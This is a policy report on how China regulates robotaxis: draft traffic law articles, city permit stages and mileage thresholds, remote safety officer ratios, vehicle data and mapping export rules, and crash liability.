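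Article 13, which applies to vehicles in general, could be awkward for robotaxi companies. It requires a company that owns a vehicle to name a person with a suitable driving licence as the vehicle's manager, and it makes no exception for cars that drive themselves. A company may be able to name the same person for several cars, but every car would need a licensed person responsible for it.

After registration, the automated function could operate within the conditions for which its maker designed it. Under a recommended standard from 2025, GB/T 45312, these conditions include the type of road, the weather, the traffic, the state of the vehicle and the state of the person who may have to take over.

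Article 96 makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that the function cannot start outside these conditions, so a warning in the handbook would not be enough. A system designed for expressways, for example, would have to stay off in a village street. Nobody may alter the function without authorisation, so an owner would not be allowed to install a hack to get around the limits.

This could loosen control as well as tighten it. Under the pilot, MIIT named the roads on which the Changan sedan may drive itself. Article 96 lists no roads or cities, and limits use only to the conditions that the maker stated and the authorities accepted at admission. A car approved for expressways could presumably use its system on expressways across the country, which would end the pilot stage for ordinary buyers.

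#### Powers to stop a system

Article 101 would have the police ministry and other departments assess the road safety risks of automated functions after they are in use. If a system posed a risk, the authorities would have to order the maker to suspend or stop its use, and the maker might have to recall or repair the cars. Officials froze the robotaxi industry's expansion in 2026 without such an article. The law would give them a clearer national basis for doing so, and would give companies a specific provision to cite if they thought an order went too far.

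Other articles hold manufacturers responsible for traffic violations and provide for compulsory insurance. None of the nine articles mentions taxis, remote safety officers or how many vehicles one person may watch. If the bill passes in this form, the transport ministry and the cities will continue to decide staffing.

### How robotaxis run legally in the meantime

A Level 4 robotaxi in China usually relies on document 97, city rules based on it, and a temporary number plate. Shenzhen, Beijing and Chongqing have also passed their own local legislation. Shenzhen lets a vehicle get proper registration without national product admission. Under measures in force since March 2026, the city's traffic police register Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles for use within the city if they appear in either the national catalogue or Shenzhen's own.

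Elsewhere the legal basis is weaker. Document 97 appears to be a normative document, a low-ranking type of rule that generally may not create new licences. This may help explain the unusual wording of local rules. In Shenzhen's Pingshan district, for example, a joint working group of officials confirms a company's safety declaration and issues notices for commercial pilots. People in the industry call these permits, and they work like permits, but on paper officials are often agreeing with the company's own declaration that its vehicles are safe.

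Trial status is convenient for regulators but less so for investors. A city can try out a service without promising to keep it, and a company that depends on temporary permission has little basis for objecting if the city doesn't renew it. Robotaxis are therefore regulated even without a national law, and officials may have more control over them than they would under a settled law.

It is less clear what will happen to these robotaxis on 1 July 2027. GB 44721-2026 will apply to models when their makers seek product admission, and a test vehicle on a temporary plate may never have gone through that process. The standard alone therefore probably won't take existing robotaxis off the road. Some cities will probably make compliance a condition of their permits, because then they won't have to design their own test.

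Sidley cites an estimate of 500,000 robotaxis by 2030, which is too many for a fleet of test vehicles on temporary plates. In the longer run, companies building robotaxis on that scale will need a model that MIIT has admitted, so they will have to pass the safety case review and the confirmation tests.

### Scale and safety in the 2026-2030 plan

The industry plan of September 2026 aims for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030 and for these vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers. The agencies want highly automated driving on highways, urban expressways and some city streets. To achieve this, they want to revise the rules on vehicle admission, road traffic, road transport, mapping and insurance. They also plan to develop a method for assessing whether a system is mature enough, using both simulation and real vehicles.

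This safety goal may not be stricter than GB 44721-2026, which requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. An attentive driver is already much safer than drivers in general, so a system that just meets the standard could also be substantially safer than the average driver. Which bar is higher depends on which drivers the agencies use for comparison and how they count crashes.

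A plan like this is good evidence that the central government wants many more automated vehicles, and local officials can infer from it that Beijing will welcome them, but it doesn't allow or forbid a company to do anything. It is weaker evidence of what those officials will do if expansion conflicts with safety, for example if a company has 10,000 cars ready and a mediocre safety record.

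## City permits and the removal of the safety driver

For now, officials in each city decide when a robotaxi may take passengers there, when it may charge them and when it may drive without a safety driver on board. They usually grant these permissions one at a time, and a company qualifies for the next one by accumulating kilometres under the last.

### The four stages in Shanghai

The Shanghai municipal government's *Measures for the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicle Testing and Application* (2021) named four stages: road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation and commercial operation. Detailed new rules for these stages took effect on 30 October 2026 and run for five years.

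Under the consultation draft of the new rules, a company applies through the district where it wants to drive. A working group from the city's industry, transport and police departments asks experts to review the application, then confirms the company's own declaration that its vehicles are safe. The company takes this confirmation to the traffic police, who issue temporary number plates. For demonstration operation, it also needs a notice from the transport commission and operating permits for its vehicles.

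| Stage | Who may ride | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Road test | Trained testers | Passed vehicle tests, insurance, a link to the city's data platform |
| Demonstration application | Volunteers who have signed an agreement | A report on its road tests and an assessment of its readiness |
| Demonstration operation | The public, in a trial business | The transport commission's notice and vehicle operating permits |
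| Commercial operation | The public | A model in MIIT's catalogue, ordinary number plates, transport licences |

A robotaxi probably can't reach the last stage until MIIT admits a Level 4 model. Shanghai's officials have therefore left the hardest safety judgment to the ministry, and they can run trial services for years without making that judgment themselves.

During the trial stages, each car must continuously send data to a city platform, and if the link fails, the company must stop until it has fixed the problem. Under the draft, companies must also submit raw recordings when a car comes close to a collision, signals for a person to take over or starts a minimal-risk response. Before a company moves up a stage, a technical body uses the driving data to assess how well the system handled different kinds of road. This data is better evidence than a crash count because it includes near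 misses, which are much more common than crashes.

The rules also restrict software changes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that during demonstration operation the working group must approve an update before the company installs it. In the two earlier stages, a small update that adds no driving function needs less paperwork. The approval requirement may be one of the most burdensome rules in the document for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

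### Pingshan's thresholds

Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, has published unusually exact thresholds. Its detailed rules took effect on 28 May 2026 and cover paid pilots as well as tests. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives the main figures:

| Before a company may | It must have completed |
|---|---|
| Test with the driver's seat empty | 15,000 km of road tests in Pingshan with the same vehicle configuration |
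| Give demonstration rides with the seat empty | 8,000 km of driverless road tests |
| Run a paid pilot with the seat empty | 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration with each car |
| Run any paid pilot | 30,000 km of demonstrations or paid pilots in China, or 10,000 km of automated demonstrations in Pingshan |

Suppose a company with no record elsewhere brings five identical cars to Pingshan. Up to five matching cars may pool their mileage for the first threshold, so each needs to drive only 3,000 km with a safety driver, or 15,000 km in all. The company then drives 8,000 km without a safety driver, followed by 1,000 km of driverless demonstrations per car, which brings the total to 28,000 km. If the driverless demonstrations count towards the required 10,000 km of demonstrations, the company needs another 5,000 km, for a total of 33,000 km. At 200 km per car per day, the fleet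 would finish the driving in 33 days, though applications and reviews between the steps would add time.

These distances are too short to show that a robotaxi is safe. If the cars drove 15,000 km without a crash, the company could say with 95 percent confidence only that they crash less than about once every 5,000 km, and ordinary drivers crash far less often than that. The thresholds are still useful because they give engineers and officials a chance to find out that a car can't handle a particular junction before it drives there alone.

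The choice between 240 hours and 1,000 km also appears in the rules of Jiangmen, Jining and Yantai, and probably comes from document 97. A car that averages 25 km/h covers 1,000 km in 40 hours, so hardly any company would choose the 240 hours.

Companies must meet conditions besides mileage. Pingshan disqualifies applicants for certain crashes and traffic violations, though some can continue after correcting the problem. Road tests on motorways and urban expressways require at least 10 million yuan of liability cover per vehicle. Companies must report a crash within 12 hours, or within one hour if the outcome is serious.

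Other places ask for much more experience. Draft rules for paid pilots in Longhua, another Shenzhen district, require 24 months of testing or demonstrations and one million kilometres of automated driving, in China or abroad. That distance is more than 30 times the national mileage that Pingshan accepts. The company must have driven 100,000 of the million kilometres in Shenzhen, and must not have been responsible for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone.

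Jiangmen, a smaller city in the same province, sets minimum numbers of vehicles and passengers too. Under its rules of September 2026, an applicant for a paid pilot needs at least 20 test plates or registrations in China, 200,000 km of road tests and 100,000 km of demonstrations. If it wants to run taxis, it must already have carried 10,000 passengers in demonstrations. It must also insure each passenger for at least two million yuan.

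These figures favour large companies. Baidu and Pony.ai can meet Jiangmen's conditions with their records from other cities, while a new company would have to find another city willing to let it start.

### From the driver's seat to the control centre

At first the safety driver sits behind the wheel and can brake or steer at any moment. Some companies then move this person to the front passenger seat, where they can stop the car in an emergency but can't drive it normally. In the last step, nobody from the company is on board and a remote safety officer watches from a control centre.

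Chinese rules often use a word meaning "unmanned" for every stage after the first. In Pingshan it means the driver's seat is empty, so a company may hold an "unmanned" permit while a staff member still sits elsewhere in the car. Reports of driverless permits are therefore easy to misread.

Since at least 2023, when its three responsible departments issued a *Technical Plan for Testing Without a Driver or Safety Officer* (2023), Shanghai has required companies to test with a safety driver before testing without one. The 2026 consultation draft adds a step on a closed track. A company has to test the car there with nobody in it, and on public roads with a safety driver, before it can apply to test on public roads with nobody in the car.

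The draft also requires the car to accept guidance and control commands from the remote centre, and emergency instructions from the traffic police. If the car can't continue driving, it must be able to change lanes as part of its minimal-risk response. A car that can only stop where it is may block fast traffic, as some did in Wuhan.

Chongqing phases out escort cars gradually in motorway tests. The city's *Trial Rules for Motorway Testing* (2026) apply to Level 3 and above. According to Chongqing's public broadcaster (2026), each Level 4 car must first complete 10,000 km safely. It then drives with one escort car in front and another behind, later with only the one behind, and finally with neither. For Level 3 cars, a combined 2,000 km across the whole batch is enough.

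Escorts protect other road users if the automated car brakes suddenly, but they also make the test easier. With a safety car in front, the automated car rarely meets a lorry cutting in or a piece of tyre in its lane, so the last phase is the first real test of how it handles them.

### Remote officers, and what they cost

National guidance on staffing is older and stricter than city practice. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines require a safety officer on board Level 4 taxis. They also require a driver or safety officer on every automated bus and coach and, in principle, on every automated lorry. Level 5 taxis may use remote officers, but only with the city government's approval, in designated areas, and with at least one officer for every three vehicles.

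In its introduction to the translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the exception as covering "driverless taxis". This is looser than the ministry's text, and someone who reads only the introduction might conclude that the ministry had approved remote supervision of today's Level 4 robotaxis.

The guidelines don't bind robotaxis on temporary plates, which usually lack product admission. But a Level 4 taxi that reached full commercial operation in Shanghai would have product admission, so the guidelines would apply to it. Read literally, they would require the company to put a staff member back in a car that had been driving without one for years. The ministry would presumably revise the guidelines first, but it hasn't done so yet.

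Shanghai by default requires one remote officer per vehicle for tests and demonstrations without staff on board, and companies need the working group's approval to go as low as one officer for three vehicles. Jiangmen allows that ratio from the start, provided the cars can reach a safe state by themselves if the connection fails.

The ratio of officers to cars determines much of a robotaxi company's wage bill. A company with 600 cars on the road at once needs 600 officers on duty at 1:1 and 200 at 1:3. An ordinary taxi company would need 600 drivers, so at 1:1 a robotaxi company replaces each driver with an officer and saves no positions. If the cars run all day and night and officers work eight-hour shifts, it needs 1,800 officers at 1:1 and 600 at 1:3, not counting days off. Moving from 1:3 to 1:6 would save only another 100 officers per shift.

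Whether one person can look after three cars depends on how often the cars need help and whether they need it at the same time. If each car needs help 2 percent of the time and the cars' problems are unrelated, two or more of an officer's three cars will need help at once only about 0.1 percent of the time, which a colleague could cover. But if a fault in shared software or a lost connection stops the whole fleet, every officer has three stranded cars. A 1:3 ratio may therefore be safe on an ordinary day but inadequate in the kind of failure that worries officials most.

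Jiangmen requires officers to have 40 hours of professional training and 50 hours of experience operating test vehicles remotely. Shanghai's consultation draft requires three years of driving experience and no record of drink-driving, but the only remote-control skill it requires is that officers know the platform well and have used one before.

#### Fifteen minutes to a stranded car

In Shanghai, if a car with no staff on board breaks down and can't continue, the company must send people to it within 15 minutes. The consultation draft had allowed two hours. This is the officials' clearest choice in favour of caution in these rules, because it costs companies money and companies had already seen a much easier version.

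The cost of meeting the 15-minute limit depends on whether staff must set out or arrive within that time. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes a duty to dispatch people, which suggests that setting out is enough. One depot could then serve the whole city. If staff have to arrive within 15 minutes, a crew that averages 20 km/h in traffic can reach only cars within five kilometres by road, so the company would need crews throughout its service area.

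The rule applies only to road tests and demonstration applications. The draft leaves demonstration operation, where passengers pay, to separate rules from the transport commission, which issued its *Implementing Rules for Demonstration Operation* in 2022. Unless those rules or the company's permit contain a similar duty, a paying passenger may have a weaker guarantee of rescue than a volunteer.

A serious crash brings a stricter response. If an airbag goes off or someone is hurt, the company must stop the activity at once and report to the working group within 24 hours. It then has five days to deliver an analysis. The same rules apply to events with a "major social impact", which could include a breakdown that hurts nobody but causes a traffic jam that is widely seen online.

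### How five cities differ

The five cities below all have local legislation on intelligent connected vehicles, but it allows different things.

| City | Local law in force since | What robotaxi companies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | April 2025 | Test with a safety officer, then without one; use results from other places |
| Wuhan | March 2025 | Run large services, including on fast roads, until the breakdown of March 2026 |
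| Shenzhen | August 2022, amended July 2026 | Charge for driverless rides in Pingshan's pilots; no citywide policy for paid pilots by July 2026 |
| Guangzhou | February 2025 | Carry paying passengers under licence, as Xpeng has since October 2026 |
| Chongqing | November 2026 | Apply for demonstration operation; test on motorways; let officers take over through a cloud platform |

Because of the city's geography, Chongqing's law also requires manufacturers to assess how their systems drive on steep roads, sharp bends and bridges, and in tunnels and fog. A robotaxi that has driven a million kilometres on Beijing's wide, flat roads may not be ready for these conditions.

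City laws rarely settle whether a robotaxi can take passengers to the airport, through the city centre or home at night, because permits apply to designated roads. Shanghai approves specific roads, areas and time periods for each company, so two companies in the same city may offer different services. A city can also stop robotaxis from driving at night or close a district to them without changing its law.

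Shanghai's choice of roads shows where its officials are still careful. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026), the city had opened 5,238.82 km of roads across about a third of its area by the end of 2025. They are mainly in Pudong, most of suburban Jiading and other outlying areas. Even in Pudong, the city left out some roads in Lujiazui, the financial district.

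Outsiders can overestimate what a city has allowed, as some did with Shenzhen's amended regulation. According to the city's gazette, the local congress passed it on 25 May 2026, to take effect on 1 July. Article 17 lets the city government "explore in an orderly way" opening the whole city to tests and demonstrations, and explore paid pilots. Social media users wrongly claimed that robotaxis would operate everywhere from 1 July, and some predicted that ride-hailing drivers would lose their jobs.

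China's official platform for refuting internet rumours responded with *Will Shenzhen Open the Whole City to Driverless Cars?* (2026). The article explains that the regulation gives the government authority to explore, and that which areas open, and when, will depend on infrastructure and safety assessments. Although the headline presents the article as an official response, it quotes an industry association and several companies, which have their own reasons to calm drivers. Its interpretation still fits the text of the regulation. The amendment also specifies who is responsible for violations and accidents when the automated system is on.

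### Do cities loosen their rules to attract companies?

There is evidence that cities compete for robotaxi companies by easing their rules, and also that they hold back because local officials will take the blame if a car kills someone or blocks a main road.

Officials themselves describe a competition between provinces and cities. In 2022 Shanghai's transport commission justified its rules for demonstration operation partly by noting that provinces and cities were "chasing one another", and named Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Wuhan and Changsha. In January 2026 the Shanghai working group for testing and demonstration claimed in its *Report on the Development of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* that the city led the country.

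Competition between cities has also affected the details of the rules. Shenzhen published a draft of looser testing rules in October 2025 (Greg, 2025, *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing*). The city's transport bureau had noted how often rival cities updated their rules and wanted to create the best business environment. It proposed testing the automated functions of as few as 2 percent of the cars in a company's first batch and ending repeat tests for cars with the same model, system and architecture. The revised rules took effect in June 2026.

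These changes aren't necessarily dangerous. If 100 cars are identical, testing all of them costs a lot and reveals little about the software. The proposed reduction in testing would be more worrying if the cars differed. For models not in an official catalogue, the bureau wanted an outside body to check that the cars were consistent.

Agreements between cities could do more to weaken the rules. In January 2026 six cities in Guangdong province, including Guangzhou and Shenzhen, agreed to recognise one another's test qualifications. Beijing and Tianjin also accept some results from elsewhere. This saves companies from repeating tests, but if a city accepts another's results without checking them, a company can qualify wherever it is easiest. Shanghai's draft is safer because it allows officials to simplify the tests for experienced companies but doesn't require them to.

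Shanghai's officials also have targets to meet. A January 2026 action plan from the same three departments that wrote the safety rules calls for more than six million passenger trips in Level 4 vehicles by 2027. Their consultation draft would let them end a company's trial if it leaves the programme idle without good reason.

Yet Shanghai could meet the plan's targets for open roads and open area without opening another street. The plan aims for more than 5,000 km of roads and 2,000 square kilometres by 2027. The city already had more than 5,000 km of open roads when the departments issued the plan, and a third of its territory is about 2,100 square kilometres. Officials seem to want many more passengers on roads that are already open.

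The evidence that officials fear blame is less direct, since they seldom put that fear in writing. Shanghai's consultation draft makes district governments responsible for managing safety in their areas, which gives them a reason to be careful about the companies they let in. The ministries' reaction to the Wuhan breakdown also showed officials in Guangzhou and Shenzhen that a failure in one city may bring an inquiry in others where nothing has gone wrong.

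Shanghai's 15-minute rule and its default of one officer per car both fit the retreat that Sidley described in Beijing and other cities. Tianjin went further in a September 2026 draft, which would require a company to pass a safety assessment before starting a paid pilot. Assessors would consider mileage, crash rates and how often people had to intervene in critical situations, which together are much better measures than 1,000 km per car. The city has not yet issued the final version.

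Companies complain about procedure too. *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* (Lu, 2026) reports that Sun Yin, who chairs a development company in the west of Shanghai, asked for one-stop approval at the city's annual political meetings in February 2026 so that companies don't have to "jump through multiple hoops". The request is some evidence that competition hasn't already stripped the rules down.

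Some restraint on robotaxis has little to do with crashes. Under the public draft of Shanghai's new taxi ordinance, the city would promote automated taxis in an orderly way but keep a cap on the total number of taxis and ride-hailing cars. If robotaxis count towards the cap, each new one may take the place of a car with a driver. The local congress adopted the ordinance on 20 November 2026, and a Shanghai broadcaster reported that it takes effect on 20 December. Limits like these protect drivers' incomes and keep traffic down, so they are weak evidence that officials fear the technology.

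The two accounts are compatible if cities compete over some rules and hold back on others. Shenzhen wants to cut testing costs and duplicate paperwork, changes that companies notice but residents don't. Shanghai became stricter about stranded cars, which residents notice immediately. A few cases can't prove a general pattern, but this explanation fits them better than either account alone. It also means that cities may be careless about risks that stay hidden until a crash, such as software that works well on the 1,000 km it was tested on but badly on other roads.

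The remote staffing ratios suggest that competition between cities has limits. The ministry's guidelines don't formally apply to cars on trial permits, so a city could try to attract companies by allowing one officer for ten cars. But Shanghai requires at least one officer for every three cars, the same minimum as the ministry's. Jiangmen also uses that ratio, although it may adjust it later. Local officials probably find it easier to defend a number that a ministry has already published.

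## Rules on where vehicle data and maps may go

Chinese officials restrict who may hold a robotaxi fleet's recordings and whether they may go abroad, because the recordings amount to a survey of the country. Each car's cameras film the street in every direction while it drives, and other cameras may film the passengers. Laser scanners measure the distance to kerbs, walls and other cars to produce a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. A satellite receiver and motion sensors fix the car's position, and the software compares all these readings with a detailed map. Companies use the recordings to improve their software, and investigators need them after a crash.

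A single recording can fall into three legal categories, and the company has to satisfy the rules for all of them. If a robotaxi films a woman walking past a county government office, her face is personal information. Chinese rules treat such offices as sensitive sites, along with military zones and defence organisations, so the video may also be "important data", the legal term for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. The video is also geographic information because it shows a street at a known position.

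### Storage in China

In 2021, five agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued the basic rules, a set of trial provisions on automotive data that took effect on 1 October that year. Schaub, Zhao and Fu (2021), of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, explain that the provisions cover carmakers, suppliers, dealers, repairers and mobility companies, so they apply to robotaxi operators as well as carmakers.

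According to Pillsbury (2021), a US law firm, important data includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, and personal data on more than 100,000 people. Companies must store important data in China. They can send it abroad only after a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration and other departments, and may send only what the assessment covered. Requiring local storage and clearance before export is known as data localisation. In August 2021 MIIT also told makers of smart cars to keep personal data in China.

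A company normally needs consent to collect personal data, but it can't ask every pedestrian its cars film. The provisions make an exception for people outside the vehicle if the company needs the pictures for driving safety and anonymises them. Passengers have more rights. If one asks a company to delete sensitive data, such as a record of their movements, the company must do so within ten working days.

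The provisions also recommend, but do not require, four principles (China Justice Observer, *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)*, 2021). Companies should process data inside the car where they can, collect nothing unless the driver chooses otherwise, use cameras with no more resolution or coverage than the function needs, and anonymise data as much as possible. These principles suit family cars better than robotaxis, because a robotaxi has no driver to choose a setting and its company needs footage of the car's mistakes to fix them.

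### Who may collect map data

The Ministry of Natural Resources regulates maps under the Surveying and Mapping Law. In a July 2024 notice, it defined surveying to include collecting, storing, transmitting and processing coordinates, video, point clouds and road layouts from intelligent connected vehicles. The definition also covers testing, so recording a robotaxi's surroundings requires a surveying licence from the car's first day on the road.

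Duan, Wang and Zuo, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, think the notice mostly spelled out existing law, but it did close a loophole. Some companies without a licence had signed agreements with licensed map firms but kept handling the data themselves. Under the notice, data for navigation or map-making must go straight from the car to a firm licensed to make navigation maps, and nobody else may have access to it. Maps and any later additions to them must pass an official review before anyone may use them. This is awkward for robotaxi companies, which want to update their maps whenever roadworks move a lane.

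China bars foreign investors from making navigation maps, so a foreign company can't get this licence itself. The stated reason is security. In October 2024 the Ministry of State Security published an article on secret mapping. Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe the risk as foreign parties using precise measurements to mark military bases and other critical sites.

Some cities are looking for easier ways to comply. In August 2025, Shanghai's planning and natural resources bureau issued trial guidelines for carmakers, ride-hailing companies and map firms. The guidelines grew out of a pilot that has run since 2022, in which vehicles on the road help collect and update map data.

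### What counts as important since 2026

For years, companies had to work out for themselves which car data was important. On 3 February 2026, eight agencies published guidance that answers much of this question. One of its official aims, as reported by China Electronics News (2026), is to make exports more convenient. Han Kun's February 2026 commentary counts 29 separate rules, of which these matter most for automated driving:

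| Data | When it becomes important data |
|---|---|
| Raw video of real surroundings | 2,000 hours or more in total |
| Raw still images | 10 million or more |
| Street images, positions or training data from cars | 100,000 or more cars in China supplied it |
| Faces outside the car | The face is at least 32 pixels across its shorter side |
| Number plates outside the car | The plate is at least 16 pixels across its shorter side |
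| Traffic at one complete junction | The data covers more than a month |
| Remote commands to cars in China | Always, if they can control functions such as doors, steering or brakes |

The video threshold is low for a robotaxi company. Twenty cars each driving ten hours a day would reach 2,000 hours in ten days. Blurring faces would not keep the company under the threshold, which is measured in hours of video. The rule in the last row would also make it difficult to supervise Chinese robotaxis from a cheaper control centre abroad.

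The guidance also treats data as exported if it stays in China but people abroad can view it, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. So an engineer in California who opens a crash video on a server in Guangzhou is receiving exported data. Companies may not split up their data to stay below a threshold.

If the data includes coordinates, street images or point clouds, the company must also complete a map review or get approval to give survey data to foreigners before it applies for the security assessment. Han Kun's lawyers say that few companies export mapping data this way, since licensed firms generally process it inside China. Registering in a free-trade zone doesn't help much either. Companies registered in a zone may export whatever the zone's list doesn't restrict, but the Beijing Municipal Government's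 list includes everything that the national guidance treats as important.

The guidance makes a few exceptions for safety. A carmaker may export the source code for a software update without an assessment if the update fixes a defect and the carmaker has filed it with the market regulator as part of a recall. Similar exemptions cover security flaws and incidents that companies have already reported to MIIT.

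Another exemption helps Chinese companies expand abroad. Companies may process data from abroad in China and send it back out without an assessment, as long as nobody adds restricted Chinese data to it. A Chinese company with robotaxis in Abu Dhabi could process the cars' footage in China, if Abu Dhabi allowed it. Huld writes in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* that little in the guidance is fundamentally new, and warns foreign carmakers that they very probably hold important data already.

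### Recorders and live feeds

Other rules require companies to keep data, or to give it to officials, so that crashes can be investigated. Under GB 44497-2024, a mandatory standard in force since 1 January 2026, automated vehicles must record what their driving system does. The record is meant to show whether the system was on and whether it had asked a person to take over. An older standard covers event data recorders, which store crash data such as speed and braking. In a Level 3 car, the maker and the person behind the wheel may disagree about whether the system was on or had asked the person to take over, and courts can now order companies to produce the record.

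Document 97, the national specification from 2021, also requires robotaxis on trial permits to transmit their identity, position, speed and acceleration in real time, and whether a person or the software is in control. They must save more detailed data, including video of their surroundings, from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure. Cities collect the live data on monitoring platforms like Shanghai's.

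Officials can use such a feed to check whether a car stayed on its permitted roads and how often the software handed over control. Positions and speeds don't show whether the car noticed a cyclist, so for that officials need camera and sensor recordings, such as those Shanghai's draft rules require after near-collisions. The public doesn't see the feed or the recordings.

### Standards due in 2027 and 2028

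Two more mandatory standards will apply security rules to the car itself. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that regulators issued both on 28 September 2026 and that they take effect on 1 October 2027. GB 48320-2026 covers the sensors that collect spatiotemporal data, meaning geographic data tied to a time and place, and GB 48319-2026 covers how the car processes that data.

An early draft of the processing standard, China's Ministry of Natural Resources' *Basic requirements of security processing for intelligent and connected vehicle spatio-temporal data* (2024), sets detailed limits, though the final numbers may differ. A car would have to disguise its coordinates with a state-approved method before storing or sending them. It could store point clouds, maps and location-tagged images covering no more than 10 km of continuous road and 200 km in total. It could send data only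 to places in China, and could not store map data on prisons, weapons depots or road surface materials.

Some of these limits may reduce road safety. Under the draft, a car could not send images or point clouds to other cars or to roadside equipment. If it detected a fallen cyclist behind a lorry, it could presumably warn the next car of the cyclist's position, but could not send a picture.

The draft applies to cars sold to the public. Robotaxi companies mostly run their own fleets, so the standard may not cover them unless the ministry widened its scope in the final version. The companies would still need a map licence or a partner that has one.

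MIIT is also preparing a mandatory standard on vehicle data security in general. It published a draft on 20 October 2026, is taking comments until 19 December, and proposes that the standard take effect on 1 July 2028. The standard would replace a recommended one from 2024, which set the 32-pixel and 16-pixel limits for faces and plates. If the final standard keeps those limits, carmakers could have to prove that their cars blur faces before they can sell them. Qi (2026) reports in *MIIT to outline standards for auto designing, R&D verification* that a vice-minister promised on 21 October to push mandatory data-security standards.

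### How Tesla dealt with the rules

Suppose Tesla wants to train its driving software in the United States on a million 30-second clips from its customers' cars in China. That is more than 8,300 hours of video, about four times the threshold for important data.

Blurring every face and number plate would satisfy only one of the rules. The clips also show streets at known positions, so the cars would have to send them directly to a licensed Chinese map firm, and Tesla can't become one. Giving the survey data to a foreign company would then require approval. After that, Tesla's Chinese subsidiary could apply for a security assessment, which the Cyberspace Administration could refuse.

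Records of how drivers steer and brake would be easier to export, because they are mainly a concern when a company combines them with images or radar data. But without the images, an engineer would not know why a driver braked.

Tesla could avoid exporting the clips by training its software in China. But the software may then be restricted, because the 2026 guidance also covers the source code and parameters of driving algorithms. These count as important data if, for example, they fall under export controls or might affect the competitiveness of Chinese industry. The guidance exempts algorithms that are already installed in a car and can't be extracted.

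Tesla accepted the storage rules early. In 2021 it announced a data centre in China and said data from cars sold on the mainland would stay in the country. In April 2024 China's carmakers' association listed Tesla's Shanghai-built models among those that had passed checks on four privacy requirements, including anonymising faces outside the car. That month Bloomberg reported Tesla had reached a mapping agreement with Baidu, which holds the licence that Tesla can't get.

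Tesla still had trouble training its driver-assistance system for China. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send training video abroad and that the US government would not let it train in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese streets from the public internet. The system had reached China by May 2026, so the localisation rules restricted one of China's most prominent foreign investors without shutting it out of the market. It's hard to say how much the rules delayed Tesla, because driver-assistance software also needs product approval.

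### Road safety, state security and protection of Chinese firms

| Rule | Main purpose | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Recorders and live feeds | Road safety | Officials can locate every trial car |
| Storage in China, assessment before export | State security | Protects personal data; costs foreign companies more |
| Map licence | State security | Reserves a market for licensed Chinese firms |
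| GB 48319-2026 and GB 48320-2026 | State security | May limit what cars can share with each other |
| Assessment of technology that affects "industry competitiveness" | Protection of Chinese firms | Also restricts Chinese companies with engineers abroad |

The evidence for protectionism is mixed. The map licence rule burdens foreign companies most, but it also burdens Chinese robotaxi companies that don't have a licence. These Chinese companies have to send their street data to a licensed firm, which could be a competitor such as Baidu. A government that only wanted to help its robotaxi industry would probably not have designed the rule this way. The competitiveness criterion is more openly economic, and it has no list or threshold, so officials can apply it almost as they like.

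Most of these rules do nothing to prevent accidents. They show that Beijing will impose delay and expense on an industry it promotes when it sees a threat to state security, but they are much weaker evidence that it would do the same for road safety. Anyone who counts every Chinese restriction on automated cars as a safety measure will overestimate how cautious China is about the technology itself.

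### The American rule on Chinese car technology

The United States also restricts connected cars, out of concern that China or Russia could use them to collect data on Americans or take control of them remotely. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bans passenger vehicles with certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027. It covers software for Level 3 automation and above, and software that connects the car to outside networks. A ban on the connecting hardware follows with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control may not sell connected passenger cars in the United States even if they build them there.

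The American ban depends on who made the software, so Baidu could not avoid it by storing all its American data in Texas. Chinese rules let Tesla sell cars with American software, but it must keep the data in China and leave the mapping to a Chinese firm. China is therefore stricter than the United States about data but less strict about foreign driving software.

The difference matters to Waymo because the Chinese company Zeekr builds vehicles for it. Waymo says the vehicles arrive without any driving or communications system and that it installs its own in the United States. Like China's map licence, the American rule does not test whether a vehicle drives safely. It would ban a Chinese system with a perfect record and allow an untested American one.

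## Who is liable when a robotaxi crashes

After a crash, Chinese officials and courts may use the car's recordings to settle three separate matters. The traffic police decide who is responsible for an offence such as running a red light. If the parties can't agree on compensation, a civil court decides who pays the victim. Prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone with a crime. A speeding motorist is usually liable in all three, but with a robotaxi the carmaker could be responsible for the offence and the taxi company for the compensation, while nobody is charged with a crime.

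The draft Road Traffic Safety Law that reached the Standing Committee in August 2026 would make carmakers responsible for traffic offences that occur while a car is driving itself, as a National Business Daily post reported. But the draft has no special rule on who compensates the victim when an automated car crashes.

### Why the present law fits badly

Under the present Road Traffic Safety Law, compulsory insurance pays the victim first, up to a limit. Drivers who hit each other then share the remaining loss according to fault. If a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist who did nothing wrong, the "motor vehicle side" pays all the remaining loss. It pays less if the pedestrian or cyclist was partly at fault, and at most 10 percent if the motor vehicle side was not at fault. The 2026 draft keeps these rules in Article 91.

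With an ordinary car, the motor vehicle side is usually the driver. When someone uses a car that another person owns, the user pays under the Civil Code, and the owner pays only if also at fault, for instance for lending the car to a drunk friend. A Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since 30 June 2026 confirms that the user owes the full amount even when the victim sues both, according to the news site Huanqiu (2026).

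A robotaxi has no obvious user. The passenger chose the destination but can't steer or brake, so it would be unreasonable to hold her liable. The taxi company owns or manages the car, but the rule on owners applies when somebody else was driving. A court can treat the company as the user because it runs the car for profit, and most courts probably would, though this stretches a rule written for borrowed cars.

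Other rules have the same problem. Penalty points go on a driving licence, which software doesn't have. Even the new draft requires drivers to remind passengers to look before opening a door, but doesn't make anyone responsible for this in a driverless taxi.

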